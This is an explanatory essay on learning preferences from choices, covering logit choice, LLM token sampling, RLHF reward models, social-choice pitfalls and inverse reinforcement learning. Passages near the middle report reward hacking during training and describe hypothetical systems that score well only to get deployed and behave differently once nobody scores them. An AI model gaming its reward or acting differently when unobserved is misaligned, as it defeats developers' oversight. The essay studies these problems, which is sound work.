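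Deliberate randomisation is the hardest case to reconcile with expected utility. The expected utility of a coin toss between two options is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than both. An agent that strictly prefers the coin toss to both options therefore violates the independence axiom for lotteries. It might randomise to hedge against uncertainty about its own tastes. According to Ok and Tserenjigmid, Agranov and Ortoleva have suggested in later work that people may randomise because they can't make a clear comparison, which would mean that some random choices result from preferential gaps.

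Asking the same person the same question repeatedly helps show why choices look random. If the randomness comes from mixing people with different fixed preferences, each person will give the same answer every time. Someone whose tastes depend on the day will tend to answer consistently within a day but differently on another. Independent errors will produce reversals even within a few minutes, with each answer unrelated to the last. Deliberately tossing a coin each time will produce the same pattern, but someone who wants to randomise might pay a small fee to have the coin tossed for them, while someone who merely makes mistakes would have no reason to.

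### Improving one option in steps

Choice frequencies can also help an observer who varies the options to distinguish between indifference, a preferential gap and noise. Suppose three travellers each choose many times between Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The first has complete preferences and is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 75%. The second has a set of utility functions that value Bangkok at anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and tosses a coin whenever those functions disagree about which option is better. The third values Bangkok at exactly 0.75 but chooses with logit noise on a scale of 0.05. The table shows how often each traveller chooses the lottery.

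| Chance of Cardiff | Indifferent at 75% | Gap from 60% to 90% | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 65% | 0% | 50% | 12% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

All three travellers take the lottery half the time when it gives a 75% chance of Cardiff. As that chance rises, the indifferent traveller switches to the lottery at once, the traveller with the gap keeps tossing a coin until the chance passes 90%, and the noisy traveller takes the lottery more and more often. This test extends the small-improvement test, which looks at a single choice, by measuring how often each traveller takes the lottery as the chance of Cardiff changes.

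*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models a person who chooses between a fixed option and an amount y, and takes y if it exceeds their indifference value plus a random error. As y rises, the frequency with which they take it traces out the distribution of the errors. People may make different errors when asked to name their indifference value directly, so the two methods can give different results even though the underlying preference is the same.

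The test works less well if the agent with a gap does not toss a fair coin. Suppose the traveller with the gap goes by whichever utility function comes to mind, and every value for Bangkok between 0.6 and 0.9 is equally likely. They then take the lottery 17%, 50% and 83% of the time when the chance of Cardiff is 65%, 75% and 85%. The noisy traveller's figures are 12%, 50% and 88%, so an observer might need hundreds of repetitions to tell the two apart. If the traveller with the gap instead always goes to Bangkok when in doubt, they switch to the lottery when the chance of Cardiff reaches 90%, exactly as if they had complete preferences and valued Bangkok at 0.9.

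Flat stretches are also ambiguous, because a traveller who values Bangkok at 0.75 but cannot notice differences of 0.15 or less would produce the same column as the traveller with the gap. The observer would have to improve both options to rule this out, as in Hare's version of the small-improvement test. Very small noise also looks like indifference unless the steps are even smaller.

A cruder test looks only at which options an agent ever picks. Ok and Tserenjigmid use one to check whether indifference alone could explain random choices. It can rule this explanation out for someone who always picks B over C but varies between A and B and between A and C, the pattern from the small-improvement test. But an agent with logit noise picks every option on every menu some of the time, so the test can't rule out that it is indifferent between everything. For such an agent, only how often it picks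 each option gives information about its preferences.

### A language model's sampling rule

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where the temperature is a positive number that the user or developer sets.

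This is the formula for logit choice, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the noise scale. Buchanan and Foster (2026) state in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that if we add to each logit an independent Gumbel draw multiplied by the temperature, and take the token with the highest total, every token has the same probability as under the sampling rule. Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as halving the noise did above. If the logit for "A" is 1 higher than for "B", the model is 2.7 times as likely to answer "A" as "B" at temperature 1, and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

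Economists who study people have to estimate utilities from choices and guess how the noise is distributed. Buchanan and Foster used open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can read, so they could record the logits after running a model once. They asked the models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, so that each choice was one token.

That restriction matters because many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The sampling rule still applies to each token, but the probability of a final answer is an average over all the reasoning that might have preceded it, so it can't be read from any single set of logits. The equivalence also requires the program to sample from the full vocabulary, but many applications exclude unlikely tokens.

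Knowing the logits does not solve the scale problem either. To infer preferences over portfolios from logits, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals a constant times the portfolio's utility, plus an amount that is the same for every option in the prompt. The added amount cancels when we compare options, but the constant remains, so a logit gap of 1 could come from a large difference in utility and a small constant, or from a small difference and a large constant. They also have to assume that the constant is the same across prompts.

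More fundamentally, the equivalence holds for any logits, even the random logits of an untrained model. A trained model gives "Paris" a high logit after the words "The capital of France is", and by the same proposition, we can call this a high utility for saying "Paris". Like the bottle cap's utility function, this one exists whatever the system does, so its existence is not evidence of a preference. For example, a model that has learned to imitate human writing might give two portfolios equal logits because half of the writers it imitates favour one and half favour the other, rather than because it is indifferent between them.

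Some of the conditions for rational choice hold automatically within a single prompt. Each token has one logit, so the ranking of the tokens is transitive, and the odds between any two depend only on their own logits. But the logits belong to the letters "A" and "B" in a particular prompt, and the model recomputes them whenever the prompt changes. Suppose the logit gap between two portfolios is 1 when the prompt lists only those two, and 0.2 when it also lists a third that is worse than both. The odds between the original two then fall from 73:27 to 55:45, even though each prompt on its own fits logit choice exactly. A stable preference would require the gap to stay the same when the menu, the order of the options or the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster say these invariances are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". When they added a clearly worse third portfolio to the prompt,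 the odds between the original two shifted by an amount that varied widely across models.

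## What is lost when a utility function is learned from comparisons?

Developers of language models use the logit formula to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a utility function, which they call a reward model. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit the reward model to these picks, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But comparisons contain less information than a utility function does, so developers have to fill in the rest with assumptions.

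### Fitting the score

The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the score, an annotator prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(j) − r(i))).

This is logit choice between two options with a noise scale of 1. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed picks most likely, which are the scores that maximise

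Σ log P(winner beats loser),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set one of them to 0.

Suppose annotators compare three answers, X, Y and Z, ten times per pair. X beats Y 7 times, Y beats Z 7 times and X beats Z 8 times. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. X won 15 of its 20 comparisons, Y won 10 and Z won 5. If Y's score is 0, then by symmetry X's is d and Z's is −d, and d has to satisfy

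10/(1 + exp(−d)) + 10/(1 + exp(−2d)) = 15.

The solution is about 0.76. These scores predict that X beats Y 68% of the time, Y beats Z 68% and X beats Z 82%, close to the observed 70%, 70% and 80%.

The developers then train the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where β is larger if the penalty is weaker. A model that used to write X and Y equally often will write X about twice as often as Y if β is 1, and about 1,900 times as often if β is 10. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects on what the model writes.

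### Pooling people who disagree

Now suppose that 51% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always chooses according to their own ranking, and every pair comes up equally often. The fitted scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
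|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C, but B has the highest score. This happens because the scores must make each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against any opponent, so the scores rank the answers by their average win rate, which is 51% for A, 74.5% for B and 24.5% for C. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Ernst Zermelo found the equality between predicted and actual wins in 1929, while working out how to rank players in tournaments, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

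Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the same thing happens with any "hidden context", which is anything that influences the annotators' choices but is not an input to the score. Examples include who the annotator is, what instructions they had and what mood they were in. If hidden context only adds noise with the same distribution for every answer, the fitted score usually ranks the answers by their average utility, but otherwise it may not. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the few who need a grant.

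Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which half of the labels identify the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They fitted one score to each half and one to the whole dataset, then used the scores to compare safe and harmful answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. The harmful answer got the higher helpfulness score for 52% of the prompts, the higher harmlessness score for 4% and the higher combined score for 25%. The harmlessness score was useless for judging helpfulness, so the developers could not have used it alone.

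Whether B is the wrong winner in the 51/49 example depends on how strongly the annotators prefer one option to another. Suppose we put their utilities on a common scale. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0, B has the highest average utility, 1.49 compared with 1.02 for A. But the majority might value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. Then A's average is 5.1 and B's is still 1.49. The annotators make the same picks in both cases, so their comparisons can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, as a result, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

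The winner also depends on details that look purely technical. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's preference on each pair, which amounts to ranking answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In the example, this puts A first.

Adding a near-duplicate answer can also change which answer scores highest. Suppose the split is 70/30 instead of 51/49. A now wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, so A has the higher score. If someone adds a paraphrase of C, which nobody ranks first, A still wins 70%, but B now wins 77% and overtakes it. This could easily happen, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide which answers count as close.

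### Cycles and gaps

Pooled preferences can also be circular even when no individual annotator's preferences are circular. If a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score, and the fitted model predicts an even split on every pair.

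*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle of this kind to show that a more detailed score does not solve the problem. A reward model represents each answer as a list of features, so it must give answers with identical features the same score. Adding features removes the error this causes, but distinguishing more answers can reveal new cycles. Dong and colleagues prove that the total error is the sum of the error from identical features and the error from cycles. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

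Preferential gaps cause a similar problem. The person who prefers better-paid accounting to ordinary accounting but ranks neither against skydiving might pick at random when they have no preference. In ten comparisons of each pair, better-paid accounting would then win about 15 times out of 20, skydiving 10 and ordinary accounting 5. Those are the same totals as for X, Y and Z, so the fitted scores are also the same, at 0.76, 0 and −0.76. An observer who looked only at the scores could not tell this person from someone with a complete but noisy ranking. The scores do get individual pairs wrong, since they predict that better-paid accounting beats skydiving 68% of the time when it actually wins half the time.

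### Learning several utilities

A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, and Benavoli and colleagues show how to learn such a set. The chooser selects every option from a menu that comes first on at least one of the chooser's utility functions. In their example with two functions, one option has utilities of 9.5 and 3.1 and another has 7.3 and 1.8, so the chooser selects only the first. If the second option instead has utilities of 9.1 and 8.9, the chooser selects both, because each comes first on one function.

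The learner models each utility function with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves, and uses the selections to rule out curves that do not fit. After 100 simulated choices among 60 options, it had recovered the shape of both functions, up to changes that preserve the order of each function's values. It also estimates the uncertainty at every point. However, the learner was given the number of functions and the rule the chooser followed. A real annotator would also have to report every acceptable answer instead of picking one.

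When the disagreement is between annotators, developers can fit a separate score to each group of similar people. Finding the groups takes more than single comparisons. If half of the annotators pick A over B, everyone may be indifferent or there may be two opposed camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise picks cannot identify such groups, and that annotators have to rank at least three answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that needs only two comparisons from each annotator, under some further assumptions about what people's preferences have in common.

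Siththaranjan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of scores to each answer, which is wide where hidden context matters. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being given information about it. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while helpfulness accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%.

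Nash learning from human feedback does without a score. Developers train a model so that annotators would prefer its answers at least half the time to those of any rival model. With the three-way cycle, this model would write each answer a third of the time. In the 51/49 example, it would always write A, even though nearly half the annotators rank A last. So this method also has to settle the disagreement, and it favours the majority.

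### Answers unlike those in the data

A score has to apply to answers that nobody has compared, so it depends on features that many answers share. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it uses only the differences in features between the two answers in each pair. If no pair differed in whether an answer contained invented quotations, the comparisons provide no information about the weight for that feature, but the trained model may still start inventing quotations.

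Sharing features can cause errors even on answers that everyone has compared. Suppose the score can depend only on length. If annotators usually prefer the longer answer, the fitted score increases with length, even for a pair in which every annotator prefers the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that scores which are weighted sums of features can violate unanimous preferences in this way, but scores that can be set independently for each answer can't.

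Training makes these errors more serious, because it moves the model towards whatever scores highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "reward-model generalization gap". The score predicts preferences well for the answers that people compared and worse for those the trained model writes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run in which a model answered medical questions and earned points for meeting listed criteria. A separate measure of quality at first rose with the training score, then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. That score did not come from comparisons, but Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had earlier found the same pattern with learned reward models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained directly on the comparisons, without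 a separate score, deteriorate similarly, sometimes before they have been through the data once.

### Language models as substitute judges

Asking people what they prefer is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly ask a language model what a person would prefer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single utility function could account for the models' answers. They gave six models short descriptions of what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They then asked how much the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

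Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $300 for an evening flight, and the flights cost $350 and $220. The user would gain $50 from the morning flight and $80 from the evening one. If the model compares the two offers directly, it should therefore estimate that the evening flight could cost $30 more before the user became indifferent between them.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers so that random variation would mostly cancel out. They then fitted a separate dollar value for each item to match the averages as closely as possible. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices. It also shows how often the two kinds of question gave significantly different results for the same pair of offers, and how often the results clearly favoured opposite offers.

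| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Pairs with different results | Pairs with opposite results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10% |
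| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2% |

Five models failed the overall consistency test in all nine combinations of item type and user description, and Qwen failed it in four. Qwen's better result probably does not mean that it is more consistent. Its error for hotels was the largest, and if its answers also varied more from one call to the next, a real inconsistency would be harder to detect.

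The errors for flights and apartments are small enough that a single utility function might still be a useful approximation, but it would be a poor one for hotels. The test has no human comparison group, and people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy, and it uses only one wording for each kind of question.

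### Does enforced consistency make a utility more correct?

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the axioms of rational choice to test and train AI systems. A developer could give a model a series of made-up budgets, ask it to divide each among several goods, and penalise it for violating GARP. The penalty could be the fraction by which all the budgets would have to shrink for the violations to disappear. Ben would get a penalty of one third, because he spent $3 each week when a basket he had revealed to be better cost $2. Andrews describes similar penalties for probabilities that expose a model to guaranteed losses and for investments that fit no combination of beliefs and utilities. None of these penalties requires human labels, and by Afriat's theorem, if a model's choices don't violate GARP, they fit some utility function.

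A consistent utility function may not be the right one. Suppose the model in the flight example answers that the evening flight would have to be $10 cheaper, instead of $30 more expensive. It could become consistent by changing this answer, or by raising its estimate for the morning flight from $400 to $440. Either change removes the penalty for inconsistency, but if the user prefers the morning flight, the first replaces a correct judgement with a wrong one. Andrews says that consistency is not enough and that these penalties can only complement other training signals.

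Forcing a model's answers to agree is more useful when its errors are random, because it averages out some of the noise in independent estimates of the same utility. But the disagreements that Ford and colleagues found remained after averaging 15 answers, so much of the error is systematic, and forcing agreement would only distribute it among the answers. Andrews cites evidence that more consistent forecasters are more accurate, but also a study in which training a model on real outcomes made it more consistent as a by-product. The correlation may therefore arise because accuracy leads to consistency, rather than the reverse.

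The 51/49 example shows more clearly that a transitive score can misrepresent preferences. The fitted score is transitive, as any list of numbers must be, but it is wrong about what most annotators prefer. Likewise, if a model represents someone's preferential gaps, penalizing incomplete preferences would push it to rank options that the person does not rank.

### The score and the trained system

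Even a utility function that captured the annotators' preferences perfectly might not describe how a system trained on it behaves. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined models tuned on human preferences. On common datasets, most of them gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one less than 60% of the time, so their probabilities were a poor guide to the preferences they were meant to learn.

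This is less surprising if, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three quite different kinds of motive that would lead a system to score about equally well. A system might want the score itself, or something closely tied to it. It might want something it can get only if its developers deploy it, and answer well for that reason. Or it might have a collection of habits, such as being polite and citing sources, that together produce high-scoring answers. The reward model would give all three systems the same scores, but they could behave very differently once nobody was scoring their answers.

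## Can an agent's goals be recovered from its actions?

An observer who cannot ask an agent to compare options can try to infer its reward function from its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell proposed it in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They thought a scientist could use it to find out what an animal is pursuing, and an engineer could use it to give a machine a skilled person's goals without writing them down.

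An engineer who wants a machine to match an expert's performance may not need to recover the expert's reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a method whose results are nearly as good as the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though the method may never find out what that function is. But someone who wants to know what a person values does need the reward function, as does someone who wants a machine to act well in situations where nobody has seen the expert act.

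### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose a robot moves among a hall, a kitchen and a study, which lie in a row. At each step it can go forward, go back or stay. It always goes forward until it reaches the study, then stays there. The observer knows that the robot plans perfectly and that its discount factor is 0.5, so each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

A reward of zero for everything fits this behaviour, because any other behaviour would earn the same. Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which rules out zero. But many other rewards also fit, including both in the table.

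| Room | Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | Forward to the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Kitchen | Back to the hall | 0 | −4 |
| Kitchen | Stay | 0 | −2 |
| Kitchen | Forward to the study | 1 | −3 |
| Study | Back to the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Study | Stay | 1 | 1 |

Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends in the study. A robot in the kitchen ranks its plans the same way under Reward A and Reward B, even though B seems to describe a robot that enjoys entering the kitchen and hates everything it can do there. Under A, going to the study and staying there is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the kitchen forever is worth 0. Under B, the first plan is worth −3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = −2, and the second is worth −2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = −4. Every plan that starts in the kitchen is worth 4 less under B. Plans that start in the other rooms are worth the same under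 both, because the extra 2 for entering the kitchen offsets a penalty of 4 one step later, which is discounted to 2.

In general, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number we like to each state. In the example, Φ is 4 for the kitchen and 0 for the other rooms. If the robot got the extra 2 for entering the kitchen without a penalty for leaving, it would shuttle between the kitchen and the study. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a way to speed up training with extra rewards. They proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant never change which behaviour is best, and that any other change to the reward might, unless we know more about the environment. *Policy Invariance under Reward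 Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the first result to games with several players, whose equilibria also stay the same.

An observer would learn more from a robot that made mistakes. If the robot chose with logit noise, the frequency of each mistake would show how much it expected to lose by making it. But the observer still could not detect shaping, because raising or lowering the value of every action in a room by the same amount leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in a standard model of a noisy agent, behaviour determines reward only up to potential shaping.

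Researchers often use a convention to pick one of the rewards that fit. For example, they can choose the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action, which is itself a reward that fits this kind of noisy agent. This makes the answer unique but adds no information about what the agent wants.

### Where the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what an observer still could not know with unlimited data of various kinds. In the table, a history is everything that happens from the start onwards.

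| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions chosen with logit noise of a known scale | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Choices between lotteries over histories | The scale, and shaping that adds the same amount to every history |
| Comparisons of parts of histories, with logit noise of a known scale | Nothing, for steps that can happen |

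The first kind of data leaves the most reward functions possible, but it is enough for an observer who only wants a machine to act well in the same environment. This assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of the best actions when several are tied. The assumption also rules out the zero reward, because all actions would then be tied and the robot would sometimes have wandered off. The result for comparisons is of limited use because it requires the noise to have exactly the logit form and assumes that the observer can ask for unusual comparisons, such as a single step against nothing at all. Comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the agent's preferences, which is not enough for planning when actions have uncertain results.

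The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose builders rearrange the rooms so that going forward from the hall leads straight to the study, and going back from the study leads to the hall. If each action keeps its listed reward, a robot with reward A still goes to the study and stays there. A robot with reward B now gets 2 for going forward from the hall and 2 for going back from the study, so it moves back and forth between them forever.

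Uncertain results cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot calls a lift that comes half the time, and the observer infers that the robot gets a reward of 1 for calling it, whether or not it comes. A reward of 201 when the lift comes and −199 when it doesn't would explain the same behaviour, because it also averages 1. In a building where the lift comes 49% of the time, this second reward averages −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward may depend on an action's result, its average for any action whose odds have changed could be any number. They conclude that these kinds of data cannot guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will work in another.

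An observer can learn more about the reward by watching the same agent in several environments. A robot that stays in the study after the rebuilding cannot have reward B. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for a common type of noisy agent, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from two sufficiently different environments. Two different discount factors in the same environment also suffice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a further proof that, with sufficiently varied environments, an observer can be sure that the inferred reward will transfer to a new environment, even without identifying the reward completely.

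### Goals and irrationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. For people, the observer has to infer this too. If a woman smokes every day and says that she wishes she didn't, we would probably say that she values her health but gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that many other explanations also fit. She may be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, or perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She may also follow a fixed routine that ignores rewards, in which case any reward fits, including zero.

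When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation here consists of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. A program that produces any such explanation can also run the planner on the reward to compute what the agent does in every situation. With a few more lines, it can assign a reward of 1 to those actions and add a planner that chooses the action with the highest reward. The explanation on which the agent is perfectly rational therefore can't be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The same is true of the explanations on which the agent is anti-rational or follows a fixed routine.

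The opposite explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. If a planner with reward R fits someone's behaviour, so does a planner that is given −R and reverses the sign before planning. The two explanations predict the same actions in every environment, so observing the person in varied environments doesn't help the observer choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three odd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle what counts as a mistake. People disagree about which choices in Allais's lotteries are mistakes, and some change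 their minds after hearing an argument.

If an assistant can't rule out any reward function, the possible losses are large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, it falls short of the best policy under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. The reversed explanation, perfect anti-rationality, is also easy to rule out in practice by assuming that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random. But that assumption doesn't tell us whether the smoker values cigarettes or gives in to temptation. For that, we would need to know how strong the temptation is.

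A person's statement that she wants to quit is useful evidence of her goals only if we assume that people usually mean such statements. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative", and think that people share many of them, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. An observer who can look inside the agent, as researchers can with language models, has evidence that their argument does not cover, but still needs a reason to interpret an internal quantity as a goal.

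*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) had already built some of these assumptions into a method of inference. Its simulated agents could have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. They could also discount hyperbolically, so that a delay matters most when a reward is close. Such an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. An agent that doesn't foresee that its preferences will change as rewards get closer may set out for a vegetarian café and stop at a doughnut shop on the way, while one that does may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

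In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a method that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. This suggests that the method's assumptions resemble people's, though 54% is barely a majority and the experiment doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

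### Small errors in the behavioural model

No behavioural model describes people exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which errors still leave an observer with the right reward, up to differences that don't affect what is best. If the observer assumes perfect planning, none do. If the observer assumes logit noise, the inferred reward still favours the right actions as long as the agent takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of its mistakes.

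If the observer also wants to rank the worse policies correctly, the noise has to be logit. The observer can still be wrong about the scale of the noise, because that error only multiplies all the inferred rewards by a constant. If health matters more to the smoker, she fails even the weaker condition, since the action she takes most often is not the best one by her own standards.

The observer also needs to know the agent's discount factor and the probabilities of each action's results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, however small the error in either, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that small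 errors would do little harm.

The robot in the three rooms shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer infers a version of reward B with a hundred times as much shaping, so that entering the kitchen earns an extra 200 and the next step costs an extra 400. With a discount factor of 0.5, this fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. But suppose the robot's true discount factor is 0.51, and a second robot pursues the inferred reward using the true factor. Going from the hall to the study and staying there is then worth

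200 − 0.51 × 399 + 0.51² × (1 + 0.51 + 0.51² + …) ≈ −3.

Staying in the hall is worth 0, so the second robot never leaves it.

This is a worst case, and an observer who preferred smaller rewards would have inferred reward A instead. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid the problem, but the observer must be sure that the true reward is among those that remain. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely.

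Slightly inaccurate records can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent's choice probabilities vary continuously with its reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed frequencies can lead an observer to infer a nearly opposite reward. Even in a large sample, someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time may seem to prefer coffee. Getting the preference wrong matters little if the person hardly cares which they drink, but the same frequencies could come from someone who cares a great deal and makes many mistakes.

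*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews experiments in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models caused large errors, and that the errors shrank as the models improved. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data first and then the reward, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

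### Watching someone who is still learning

People also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that they like thrillers most. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoys each film.

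The first assumption is only that the learner has no regret in the long run. Regret is the total reward the learner has missed by not always taking the best action, and "no regret" means that the average regret per choice falls towards zero. For example, a viewer might miss 10 units of enjoyment over the first 100 films and 100 units over the first 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The observer can then find the best action with a simple rule, which is to guess the learner's most recent action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this rule's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's. But the observer may never find out how large the rewards are. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but also has none if all genres are worth the same. No method can distinguish these cases, so the error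 in the estimated rewards may never shrink.

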